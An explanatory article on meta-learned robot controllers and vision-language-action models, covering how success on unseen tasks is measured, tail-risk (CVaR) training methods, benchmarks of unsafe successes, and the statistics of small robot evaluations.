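# Safety of meta-learned controllers on unfamiliar tasks, and what average success rates leave out

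## What is a meta-learned controller, and how is its success measured?

A controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings, such as camera images and joint angles, into actions, such as motor torques. Most learned controllers do one job. Engineers train them on a large amount of data for that job, and a different job requires new data and new training. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is an attempt to avoid this repetition. A meta-learned controller trains on many related jobs so that it can later learn another one from very little information, such as a single demonstration.

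Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that meta-learning needs far more training data than ordinary learning. It also fits the learning procedure to the training tasks, which may make that procedure less useful on other tasks. Researchers usually judge a meta-learned controller by its average success rate on tasks it did not train on. Safety also depends on how the controller behaves on odd or badly specified tasks, which that average may not predict.

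### Tasks, cues and the two stages of learning

In one example task, a simulated robot arm is at a table with two objects and a red target circle. The arm receives a short video of an identical arm pushing one of the objects onto the circle. It must then push the same object there, starting from a new arrangement of the table.

A task is one goal in one setting. In this example, it is a particular pair of objects, one the target and the other a distractor. The objects' positions change from trial to trial, but the pair and the roles stay the same. Swapping the roles makes it a different task. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) formally defines a task by a loss that scores the outcome, a distribution over starting conditions, the dynamics (how one state leads to the next), and the episode length. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement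 Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses nearly the same list. It adds a common convention that all tasks in one family share an observation format and episode length, while the loss, dynamics and starting conditions may vary.

The task distribution, p(T), is the population the tasks come from. For the arm, it is whatever procedure picks the objects, their textures, weights and friction, and each object's role.

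The cue is the information the controller uses to identify its task. The term comes from *Modeling Task Uncertainty for Safe Meta-Imitation Learning* (Matsushima, Kondo and colleagues, 2020), where it refers to the demonstration video. It applies equally well to a written instruction or, when there is no demonstration, to the controller's own first attempts. In task inference, the controller uses the cue to form an internal estimate of the task.

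Learning across the training tasks is meta-training. In the pushing example it repeats one cycle many times:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the training set, and two demonstrations of each.
2. Give the controller the first demonstration as the cue.
3. Have it predict the arm's actions in the second demonstration, where the objects lie elsewhere.
4. Change the controller's parameters so as to reduce the error on the second demonstration.

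A controller that merely replayed the cue would do badly, because the table changes between the two demonstrations. In meta-testing, the researchers then give the controller a cue for each task they kept out of training and let it act.

Written as a formula, meta-training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

E over tasks T drawn from p(T) of [ loss on T after adapting to the cue for T ].

The E stands for an expected value, or average. Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, give the standard objective for controllers that learn from reward, which is to maximise the total reward, with later rewards discounted, averaged over tasks. The average is therefore both the goal of training and the final score. Test scores are often defined less exactly than the training goal. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that papers tend to illustrate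 their performance measures in figures and captions and rarely define them mathematically, which makes it harder to compare methods fairly.

### Three ways of adapting

Methods differ most in what they do between the cue and the first action. Beck and colleagues group the methods that adapt within a few episodes into three broad families.

**Gradient steps on the new task.** The best-known method here is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced. It adapts by ordinary training, only very little of it. Starting from parameters θ, the controller takes one or a few steps that reduce its loss on the cue for task i:

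θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here α is the step size and ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Meta-training adjusts the starting point θ so that the adapted parameters θᵢ′ do well on fresh data from the same task:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The second gradient is computed by differentiating through the first step. MAML therefore optimizes for parameters that improve a lot with a little training, even if they don't perform well on any task before that training.

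*One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2017) applies this to demonstrations in a method called meta-imitation learning (MIL). The loss is the squared difference between the controller's actions and the demonstrator's. This loss can't be computed from a video alone, because the video doesn't record the demonstrator's actions, so MIL also learns a loss for these videos. An extra output layer, which the controller uses only while adapting, computes a number from the video frames. Meta-training adjusts that layer so that reducing the number makes the controller better at the task.

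**An inferred task variable.** The parameters can also stay fixed while a second network condenses the cue into a short list of numbers, which the controller receives with each camera image. James, Bloesch and Davison built TecNets this way in *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning* (2018). One network turns the first and last frames of a demonstration into a vector of 20 numbers, and averages the vectors when there are several demonstrations. The training loss draws together vectors from demonstrations of the same task, pushes apart those from different tasks, and trains the control network to act correctly given the vector. Matsushima and colleagues' PETNet keeps almost the same architecture but returns a mean and a variance for each number, and uses the variance to estimate task uncertainty.

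PEARL does something similar without a demonstrator. In *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), the controller holds a probability distribution over the task variable. It draws one value, acts for a whole episode as though that value were right, and then uses what happened to narrow the distribution. Li and colleagues place VariBAD in the same group. Ideally, both methods would use exact Bayesian updating, which multiplies the probability of every candidate task by how well that task predicted each new observation. The exact calculation is generally intractable in complex settings, so a trained network approximates it.

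RL² is the standard example of a controller that adapts through memory of recent experience. It uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each moment to the next, and takes in the environment's current state, the last action and the last reward. During meta-testing, the network's weights stay fixed and only its internal state changes. That state is not reset between episodes of the same task, so the network can use what happened in the first episode when it acts in the third. No component is explicitly designed to identify the task, so if the network infers the task at all, it does so within its internal state.

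The choice between these families affects how a controller handles unfamiliar tasks. Beck and colleagues note that MAML's gradient steps can, under specific conditions, learn any task, including one outside the training distribution. RL² comes close to the best possible behaviour on the distribution it trained on, but generalising beyond it is hard. MAML may lose much of its advantage when it adapts with only one step on one demonstration, as in MIL. Newer designs also combine the families. *Meta-Controller* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adapts to new tasks and new robot bodies at the same time from about five demonstrations. It chooses actions by comparing its current state with states in the demonstrations, and it also fine-tunes a small share of its parameters.

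### Robots that follow instructions

Much of the recent evidence about unfamiliar tasks comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Like a meta-learned controller, a VLA is a single network that covers many tasks, and a cue at the time of use determines which one it performs.

A VLA is usually trained differently, mostly by imitating a large pool of demonstrations labelled with instructions. This training includes no practice at adapting to a new task from a little data. The most similar setting in Beck and colleagues' survey is multi-task reinforcement learning, where the agent has a true representation of the task from the start and doesn't need to discover it. Such an agent gets no data from a new task before it acts, so it either generalises at once or fails.

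The comparison is imperfect, because an instruction is not a true representation of the task. "Push the cup" doesn't specify which cup to push when there are two on the table. A VLA therefore also has to infer the task from words and an image, and it can infer wrongly. Findings about misread cues may well carry over from one kind of system to the other, but findings about gradient steps or trial and error mostly will not. The boundary between the two kinds of system is also not fixed. Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that once required specially designed training, and that it is difficult to tell without precise measures whether those abilities amount to meta-learning.

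### The pushing benchmark

The two-object example is a benchmark that Finn, Yu and colleagues built in the MuJoCo physics simulator for their work on MIL. The arm has seven joints, and the controller sets the torque on each. The objects are 116 shapes from a website of 3D models, including chess pieces, teddy bears and pufferfish. The researchers used 105 of the shapes for meta-training and kept the other 11 for evaluation, along with new surface textures. The objects also vary in size, friction and mass.

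In the version that Matsushima and colleagues describe, meta-training and validation use 769 tasks, and another 74 are held out. The controller attempts each held-out task six times, for 444 trials in all. A trial succeeds if the target object is inside the circular goal area for at least 10 of the episode's 100 timesteps. Nothing else in the episode counts, including what happens to the distractor and whether the target is still in the goal area at the end. Random actions succeed 0.45% of the time.

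The table gives published success rates for controllers that receive one demonstration. The trial counts were calculated from the percentages. "LSTM" (long short-term memory) is a type of recurrent network that Finn, Yu and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Method | Cue at meta-testing | Success rate | Successes in 444 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | video only | 34.23% | 152 |
| MIL | video only | 66.44% | 295 |
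| TecNets, no training on cue actions | video only | 70.72% | 314 |
| PETNet | video only | 72.52% | 322 |
| TecNets, full training | video only | 77.25% | 343 |
| MIL | video and robot state | 72.52% | 322 |
| MIL | video, robot state and actions | 85.81% | 381 |

These results date from 2017 to 2020, so they don't show what robots can do now. TecNets has two entries because its full training includes a loss on the actions in the cue demonstrations, even though the finished controller receives only video. PETNet never uses those actions, so Matsushima and colleagues treat the TecNets rate of 70.72% as the fair comparison, which PETNet beats by eight trials. Two methods with different cues share the rate of 72.52%.

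The content of the cue matters more here than the choice among MIL, TecNets and PETNet. MIL succeeds in 86 more trials when the cue includes the robot's state and actions as well as video. On video alone, the best TecNets result beats MIL by 48 trials. Extra demonstrations help less. With five videos instead of one, MIL's success rate rises to 70.50% and TecNets' to 80.86%.

### What "new" can mean

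Papers on these systems commonly report success on "new" or "unseen" tasks. These terms can refer to at least three situations, and a controller can do well in one and badly in the others.

In a **held-out task from the same distribution**, one of the objects is a chess piece that was not in the training set. The arm and camera are the same, the scene still has two objects and a red circle, and the job is still to push. Meta-learning methods generally assume this case. Rakelly and colleagues, for instance, state in their problem definition that the test task comes from the same p(T) as the training tasks.

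**A task outside the distribution** might be to lift the object, or to push it with a different gripper. James and colleagues expect their own method to do poorly on such tasks. Their example is a TecNet trained to place items in containers, which would not be able to learn pushing from a few demonstrations. The line between this case and a held-out task is not sharp. When James and colleagues tested a TecNet on a real arm, it succeeded in about 73% of attempts to place items in containers it had never seen. Most failures involved cups or plates, and the researchers suspect this was because all the containers in the training set were bowls. Whether placing an item in a cup is a held-out task or one outside the distribution depends on how one describes the distribution, and the controller has only been trained on samples from it.

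**A familiar task with an ambiguous cue.** A demonstration can fit more than one task even when the objects and the job are ordinary, perhaps even part of the training set. Matsushima and colleagues found such videos in the pushing data. In some the arm pushes both objects, and in one the distractor completely hides the target. In these cases the controller lacks information rather than skill. A second, clearer demonstration can settle which object to push, but it will do little for a controller that has never learned to lift.

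The pushing benchmark tests only the first of these situations. All its tasks are pushing tasks, as Matsushima and colleagues acknowledge, and its demonstrations come from expert controllers carrying out a known task. The few ambiguous videos got in by accident, in both the training and held-out tasks, and the published rates do not separate them from the rest.

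## How can a good average hide tasks that always fail?

PETNet succeeded in 322 of 444 trials on the pushing benchmark, or 72.52%. The controller attempted each of the 74 tasks six times, but Matsushima and colleagues report only the overall average, which doesn't show how the 122 failures were divided among the tasks. Two hypothetical cases with the same average show how different that division could be.

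In the concentrated case, 20 tasks fail on all six attempts (120 failures), two fail once each, and the other 52 succeed every time. In the spread case, 48 tasks fail twice and the other 26 fail once. The table gives the success rate on the worst tenth of the tasks, the worst half, and all of them.

| Tasks included, worst first | Concentrated failures (hypothetical) | Spread failures (hypothetical) |
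|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% (7 tasks) | 0% | 66.7% |
| Worst 50% (37 tasks) | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| All 74 tasks | 72.5% | 72.5% |

The two robots are very different for someone who wants one particular task done. When failures are spread out, trying again usually works. If attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds at a task two-thirds of the time will fail three times in a row only about 4% of the time. When failures are concentrated, trying again doesn't help with the 20 bad tasks. But concentrated failures are easier to deal with once someone has found them, because an operator can avoid giving the robot those tasks.

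The controller with the higher average can also be the worse choice for a buyer who wants to avoid tasks that always fail. MIL, given the same kind of video cue, has 295 successes and 149 failures. If it failed twice on every task, plus one extra time on one of them, it would succeed about 64% of the time on its worst seven tasks. PETNet has the higher average, but if its failures were concentrated on a few tasks, its success rate on its own worst seven would be 0%. The published figures don't rule this out. Per-task results would settle much of the question, although six attempts per task give only a rough estimate of each task's success rate.

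### CVaR over tasks

The figure for the worst tenth is an example of conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that banking regulators also use. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, apply it to meta-learned controllers. Let V(T) be the controller's average result on task T, and let q be the value that a fraction α of tasks fall at or below. Then

CVaR at level α = E[ V(T) | V(T) ≤ q ]

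which is the average result over the worst fraction α of tasks. With α = 1 it is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0 it becomes the result on the single worst task.

The calculation has to average the trials within each task before selecting the worst tasks. Selecting the worst tenth of trials instead would not distinguish the two hypothetical cases, because about 27% of trials fail in each, so the selected trials would all be failures in both.

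Ordinary meta-training maximises the mean of V(T), so it can lower performance on a hard task in exchange for small gains on others. Suppose there are ten equally common tasks, and a change to the parameters raises the success rate by 2 points on nine of them and lowers it by 15 points on the tenth. The average rises by 0.3 points, so the change counts as an improvement. The objective treats a loss on a task that was already going badly the same as an equal loss on an easy one.

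An alternative is to maximise the result on the single worst task. Greenberg and colleagues object that in some problems the worst case is bad whatever the controller does. Some medical treatments, for example, can't prevent certain patients from dying, and an objective based only on those patients gives little guidance. Worst-case training also tends to lower average performance a lot. CVaR is a compromise in which the designer chooses how many of the worst tasks to include.

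### Training on the hard tasks

The most direct way to maximise CVaR is to run the controller on a batch of tasks and train on only the worst fraction α, a method Greenberg and colleagues call CVaR-ML. It has a theoretical advantage over the same method in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the tail consists of the worst episodes on a single task. In that setting, changing the controller also changes how likely those episodes are, which can skew the training gradient so badly that it points the wrong way. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this skew disappears when the tail consists of tasks, because the controller doesn't affect how often task conditions such as rain occur.

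The drawback is waste. At α = 0.05, a batch of 100 tasks yields five that are useful for training, and the other 95 go unused. RoML (Robust Meta RL), the main method in the same paper, avoids this by changing which tasks the controller meets in the first place. It works as follows:

1. Describe the tasks by one or more numbers, such as the mass of the robot's body, and set up an adjustable probability distribution over those numbers. At the start it equals the true task distribution.
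2. Draw a batch of tasks from the adjustable distribution, run the current controller on each, and record the return (the total reward).
3. Use the whole batch for one ordinary training step of an existing meta-learning algorithm, such as VariBAD or PEARL.
4. Select the tasks with the lowest returns, normally the lowest fifth of the batch. If more than a fifth score below the threshold for the worst α of the true distribution, select all of those.
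5. Refit the adjustable distribution so that tasks like the selected ones become more likely, and go back to step 2.

The refitting in step 5 is the cross-entropy method, a standard technique for sampling rare events. Each task z in the batch carries a weight

w(z) = (probability of z under the true distribution) / (probability of z under the adjustable one)

which corrects for the fact that the batch already contains too many hard tasks. The weights also let the algorithm estimate the true threshold in step 4 from a skewed sample. Which tasks are hard changes as the controller improves, and the sampling follows. In the ideal case, where the sampler finds exactly the tail, RoML needs up to 1/α times less data than CVaR-ML, or 20 times less at α = 0.05.

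Greenberg and colleagues show the difference in behaviour with a small navigation problem called Khazad Dum. The agent must reach a target quickly without falling into an abyss. The short route crosses an uncovered bridge, where rain makes the floor slippery and adds random noise to the agent's movements. Each task has a fixed level of rain, which the agent isn't told. Light rain is common and heavy rain is rare. VariBAD, which maximises the average return, learns to take the short route and occasionally falls. CVaR-ML and RoML, which optimise CVaR at α = 0.01, learn to take a longer route that is slower but gives better results on the rainiest tasks. RoML's average return stays competitive with VariBAD's.

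The larger test uses the MuJoCo simulator, with a running cheetah, a walking humanoid and a walking ant. Some environments vary the target speed or location between tasks. Others vary body mass, either alone or together with head size and damping. Three more cheetah environments vary ten physical properties at once. Greenberg and colleagues added RoML to VariBAD in all 12 environments and to PEARL in the six cheetah ones, with α = 0.05, 1,000 test tasks and 30 training runs of each. CVaR improved in all 18 comparisons, and the mean improved slightly in five.

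The improvement varies widely. For the cheetah with varying mass, VariBAD's CVaR return rises from 1,072 to 1,259, or about 17%. For the ant with a varying body it rises only from 1,365 to 1,368, and in one of the PEARL comparisons from 1,140 to 1,141. These two gains are well within the variation between training runs, so the consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single small gain. Some gains correspond to visible changes in behaviour, such as the humanoid learning to handle a heavy body by leaning forward so that gravity pulls it along. CVaR-ML failed to learn in the cheetah environments, possibly because it trains on so little of each batch.

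RoML requires its designer to know the task distribution and choose the training tasks, which may not be possible outside a simulator. The adjustable distribution must also suit the problem. If it has only one peak, it can oversample only one cluster of hard tasks and would miss a second. RoML would be hard to apply to the pushing benchmark, whose tasks are pairs of objects such as a teddy bear and a chess piece, because there is no obvious numerical scale along which their difficulty changes smoothly. Even if RoML improves results on the rare tasks of a known distribution, it does not guarantee good results on tasks outside it. Limiting what a controller may do while it is still adapting requires other methods.

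Later work has carried tail training over to MAML. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, analyse an earlier method called DR-MAML, which minimises

ξ + 1/(1 − α) × E[ max(loss − ξ, 0) ]

over both the parameters and the threshold ξ. The loss is the one that remains after adapting to a task, and α here is the share of tasks to leave *out*, so α = 0.9 means the worst tenth. Tasks with a loss below ξ contribute nothing beyond the threshold itself. In practice each update first adapts to every task in a batch and estimates the threshold, then changes the starting parameters using only the tasks above it.

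Lv and colleagues model this as a game in which one player picks the hardest tasks for the current parameters and the other adjusts the parameters in response. They show that the process converges under certain conditions. They also identify a practical weakness in the threshold, which has to be estimated from very few tasks. If the tail is the hardest tenth of a 20-task batch, the estimate depends on about two tasks, and a poor estimate means training on the wrong tasks. They report that more accurate estimates make the trained models more robust.

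All these methods identify hard tasks by their low return or high loss. This works in Khazad Dum, because falling into the abyss lowers the return. But if a robot knocks over a glass and the score doesn't reflect it, the task looks easy, and focusing on the worst-scoring tasks won't find it.

### What a success can leave out

The score on the pushing benchmark, for instance, does not measure what happens to the distractor. Most measurements of what happens during successful trials are recent and concern VLAs rather than meta-learned controllers. Many use LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks on which the best VLAs now succeed more than 95% of the time. According to *LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, these rates are so high partly because LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. The results below are therefore mostly about familiar tasks.

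Success rates can also leave out what the robot did to the object. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built MetaFine, an evaluation framework that checks whether the robot used the right part of an object and moved it in the right way. If the instruction is to grasp the cap of a bottle, a firm grip on the body counts as a failure. They tested seven policies (a policy is the trained network that picks the robot's actions), each fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations per task. The best policy on each task succeeded in 80% of trials at grasping the right part, 85% at flipping a switch, 68% at pressing a part such as a button, and only 12% at rotating an object about a set axis.

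Xu and colleagues contrast the 80% with the rates above 95% that standard benchmarks often report for grasping an object anywhere. The two figures come from different trials, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the looser criterion raises the success rate. Their main claim, that existing evaluations inflate ability by up to 70%, also includes the effect of changes such as severe lighting, which is separate from how strictly a trial is scored.

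Collisions are a more direct form of harm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to LIBERO scenes, either close to the target object or in the robot's path. They report collision avoidance and task completion as separate rates. Reporting both is better than reporting success alone, but it doesn't show how often the robot completes the task without a collision. If a policy completes 80% of episodes and avoids collisions in 70%, it could do both in anywhere from 50% to 70% of episodes. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which tests a collision filter on SafeLIBERO, uses this combined rate as its main measure. It also adds obstacles that move during the episode.

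### Unsafe successes on two standard benchmarks

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured harm on existing tasks without adding obstacles or retraining the policies. They ran 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and checked recordings of all 22,500 episodes against a list of physical limits.

The limits cover eight kinds of event. Three concern contact force, with a ceiling of 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20 kg object. The others are moving an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 mm, tilting a held object by more than 15° in transport, letting it slip by 2 cm, exceeding a joint's torque limit of 87 newton-metres, and the arm hitting itself. Fan and colleagues took the values from sources such as safety standards and hardware limits rather than from the policies' behaviour. They apply a limit only where it makes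 sense, so the tilt limit doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting it.

The table shows six of the 27 results. The "safe" column counts all episodes, including failed ones, and the last column was calculated from the published rates.

| Policy | Benchmark | Success | Safe | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17% |
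| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 25% |
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 16% |
| π0 | RoboCasa-365 | 32.4% | 44.1% | 38% |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 46% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 46% |

Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeed more than 90% of the time, but each breaks at least one limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successes are unsafe. A higher success rate also does not indicate safer behaviour. GR00T-N1.7 succeeds far more often than OpenVLA-7B but is less safe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completes nearly twice as many kitchen episodes as GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 with about the same share of safe ones, so unsafe successes make up 37.7% of all its episodes, compared with 20.0% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1.

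Failed episodes break a limit more often than successful ones (58% compared with 22%), but the success rate at least reflects those failures. The 3,324 unsafe successes that Fan and colleagues count would all have been included as good results.

These percentages depend heavily on where one sets the limits. Fan and colleagues rescored the same episodes with different values, and the average unsafe share of successes changed as follows:

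| Limits | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| Force ceiling of 100 N | 37.2% | 71.1% |
| Default (200 N) | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force ceiling of 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Force, movement, tilt and torque all relaxed | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The limits in the last row are 500 N of force, 5 cm of movement by a bystander object and 30° of tilt. Most unsafe successes on LIBERO stay within these loose limits, but nearly a fifth of successes in the kitchen exceed them. The force readings are also uncertain. Half of the LIBERO episodes that exceed the force ceiling do so for no more than one control step (0.05 seconds) at a time, and the size of such a brief spike depends partly on how the simulator calculates contact. When Fan and colleagues ignored single-step spikes, 26% to 46% of RoboCasa-365 successes were still unsafe. A small trial on a real arm, which checked two kinds of limit from video, found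 4 unsafe episodes among 26 successes. This shows that the problem isn't purely an artefact of simulation, but the trial was too small to estimate how often it occurs.

A likely cause is that neither training nor scoring penalises the harm. The policies learn to reproduce actions or reach an end state, and neither objective accounts for contact force or a displaced cup. The imitation loss that MIL, TecNets and PETNet use doesn't account for them either. This is a reason to expect unsafe successes from meta-learned controllers too, but it doesn't show how often they would occur.

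Fan and colleagues also trained a policy using information about which successful episodes were safe. They took a VLA called π0.5, which had a success rate of 99.5% on one group of LIBERO tasks, and collected 607 pairs of its own successful episodes. Both episodes in a pair started from the same scene, but only one was safe. Success labels could not have taught the policy to prefer the safe episode, because both episodes succeeded. Training it on this preference raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell to 98.7%.

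Unsafe successes also cluster by task, much like the failures in the concentrated pushing case. For each of 58 tasks, Fan and colleagues identified the policy whose successes were least often unsafe. On 15 of those tasks, even that policy was unsafe in at least 20% of its successes. On one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode by every policy broke a limit. The task may be impossible without hard contact, in which case the limit is wrong for it, or all nine policies may have picked up the same bad habit. Someone who saw only the success rate for that task would have no reason to investigate.

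## How many tests would show that failures are rare?

The 444 trials on the pushing benchmark cover only 74 tasks, with six attempts at each. If the controller pushes the distractor on the first attempt at a task, it will probably do so again on the second, because both attempts use the same two objects. Repeated attempts therefore mostly give information about that one task, and the 444 trials provide less evidence about new tasks than trials on 444 different tasks would.

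The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate p after n trials is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For PETNet's 72.52% this gives ±4.2 points, but the formula assumes that all 444 trials are independent. When trials come in groups, the standard correction is to divide n by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per task and ρ is the within-task correlation, which ranges from 0, where trials of the same task are no more alike than trials of different tasks, to 1, where all trials of a task have the same result. The published results don't include ρ, so its values in this table are assumptions.

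| Within-task correlation | Design effect | Effective number of trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 444 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 127 | ±7.8 points |
| 1 | 6 | 74 | ±10.2 points |

In the hypothetical case where 20 tasks always fail, the correlation is about 0.98, so the interval is close to the widest in the table.

More attempts at the same tasks barely help. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 6 to 60 attempts per task brings the total to 4,440 trials but raises the effective number only from 127 to 146. Ten times as many tasks, with 6 attempts each, would raise it to about 1,270.

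Even 74 may overstate the number of independent tests. Only 11 shapes were kept for evaluation, so the same ones presumably recur in many of the held-out tasks. A controller that can't push one of them could fail on every task that includes it.

These intervals also make the ranking of methods less certain. PETNet's lead over TecNets is eight trials, or 1.8 percentage points, and its margin of error would be about 6 points even if all the trials were independent. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would need nearly 10,000 independent trials of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Comparing the methods task by task might take fewer trials, but it requires the per-task results.

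### A test with no failures

Suppose a controller completes all 74 tasks. A controller that fails on a fraction p of tasks passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 74, the bound is 4.0%, so a controller with a perfect score on the benchmark could still fail on one new task in 25.

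Here too, n must be the number of tasks. If the controller succeeded in all 444 trials, using n = 444 would give a bound of 0.7%, which is far too optimistic if failures cluster by task. Counting a task as passed only if all six attempts succeed gives the 4.0% bound again, but now it applies to the share of new tasks with at least one failure in six attempts.

The number of tasks needed rises quickly as the target gets stricter, and a single failure raises it by more than half:

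| Failure rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The whole pushing benchmark has 843 tasks, including its training tasks, which is too few to support a 0.1% bound on the failure rate. Running 2,995 tests on a real robot would take about 250 hours, assuming five minutes per test, and each test would need a new task.

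The same calculation works for any yes-or-no outcome. An evaluator could count a trial as a failure whenever the controller violates a constraint, even if it reaches the goal. The bound would then apply to the share of trials with a violation.

### Small samples in practice

Robot evaluations are usually much smaller than this. Fewer than 50 trials is common, according to *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024), a paper on policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 10 to 60 trials per setting. Trials take time because a person has to reset the scene after each one and large policies run slowly.

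Vincent and colleagues recommend reporting a lower bound on the success rate as well as the rate itself. The standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the zero-failure calculation to any number of failures. They use a slightly tighter version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. The improvement is greatest in small samples.

In one experiment, a robot arm had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. Vincent and colleagues tested it 50 times with other objects present, none of them red, and 50 times with a second red object in view. The arm succeeded 38 times (76%) in the first setting and four times (8%) in the second. At 95% confidence, these results show only that the true success rate is at least 64.1% in the first setting and at least 3.5% in the second. A user who needs a success rate of 60% could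 accept the arm in the first setting, but a user who needs 70% could not.

The bound requires independent trials under unchanging conditions. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to write down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before they begin. The bound would be invalid if evaluators kept testing until they had enough successes, or if they tested through sunset as the light in the room changed.

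Comparing two policies creates a similar temptation. A conventional test requires a fixed number of trials, and if the result is unclear, the evaluator can't simply add more trials and test again. Each extra look at the data is another chance to find a difference by luck. Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test called STEP that allows repeated looks:

1. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable chance of a false conclusion, such as 5%.
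2. Before any trials, a program calculates which pairs of success counts would justify stopping at each point. It spreads the 5% evenly over all the possible stopping points.
3. After each trial of both policies, the evaluator checks the counts and either stops or continues.
4. If the maximum arrives without a decision, the test gives no winner.

On a towel-folding task, Snyder and colleagues compared an early and a late version of the same policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials. STEP needed only 19 to 23 trials of each to detect the difference, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Smaller differences required many more trials. In a simulated task with success rates of 40.0% and 56.4%, and a stricter 1% limit on false conclusions, STEP needed 131 trials of each policy. When two VLAs controlled a real arm to put a carrot on a plate, their success rates were 68% and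 76%, and 100 trials of each were not enough to decide between them. Many published comparisons with 10 to 60 trials could not have reliably detected a gap of this size.

The towel test also shows how easily trials can end up clustered. Its 50 trials used five starting arrangements, ten times each. The result is good evidence about those five arrangements, but the formal guarantee requires a new random arrangement for every trial.

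### Guarantees from the training environments

The methods above need test tasks that were not used in training. PAC-Bayes control (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead derives a guarantee from the training data. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) developed it in *PAC-Bayes Control* for robots that must act in a new environment without practicing there. An environment is everything outside the robot that affects the outcome, such as an obstacle field or an object to grasp, so each environment counts as a task.

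Results on the training environments are too optimistic on their own, because training favours whatever works in those particular environments. The theorem corrects for this with a penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ,

C_D(P) ≤ C_S(P) + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N / δ) ] / 2N )

The terms are:

- **C_D(P)** is the expected cost in new environments from the distribution D. Costs lie between 0 and 1. If a failure costs 1 and a success costs 0, this is the failure rate.
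- **C_S(P)** is the average cost in the N training environments, which must be independent draws from D.
- **P** is a probability distribution over controllers. The robot picks its controller at random from P.
- **P₀**, the prior, is the distribution that the designer fixes before seeing any training environments. It doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor choice weakens the guarantee.
- **KL(P‖P₀)** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved P away from P₀. It is zero if they are identical.
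- **δ** is the allowed chance that an unrepresentative set of training environments makes the inequality false.

Training minimises the whole right-hand side, so it departs from the prior only when the reduction in cost outweighs the larger penalty.

Suppose there are 50 candidate controllers and the prior gives each the same probability. After training on 1,000 environments, P is split equally among ten of them, which fail in 8% of the training environments on average. Then KL(P‖P₀) = ln(50/10) = 1.61. With δ = 0.01, the other term is ln(2√1000 / 0.01) = 8.75. The penalty is √(10.36 / 2000) = 0.072, so the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate is 8% + 7.2% = 15.2%. With 100 training environments and the same 8%, the limit would be 29.5%. A sharper form of the theorem, which requires solving an equation numerically, lowers the 15.2% to 12.5%.

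Majumdar and colleagues use the sharper form for their results, all with δ = 0.01. The ground vehicle in the table is a simulated robot that uses a depth sensor to steer between cylinders. It has 50 candidate controllers, as in the example. The grasping controller is a neural network that chooses where a simulated arm should grip an object.

| Experiment | Training environments | Guaranteed failure rate (at most) | Measured failure rate |
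|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Ground vehicle | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Ground vehicle | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Grasping | 2,000 | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 | 11.4% | 10% |

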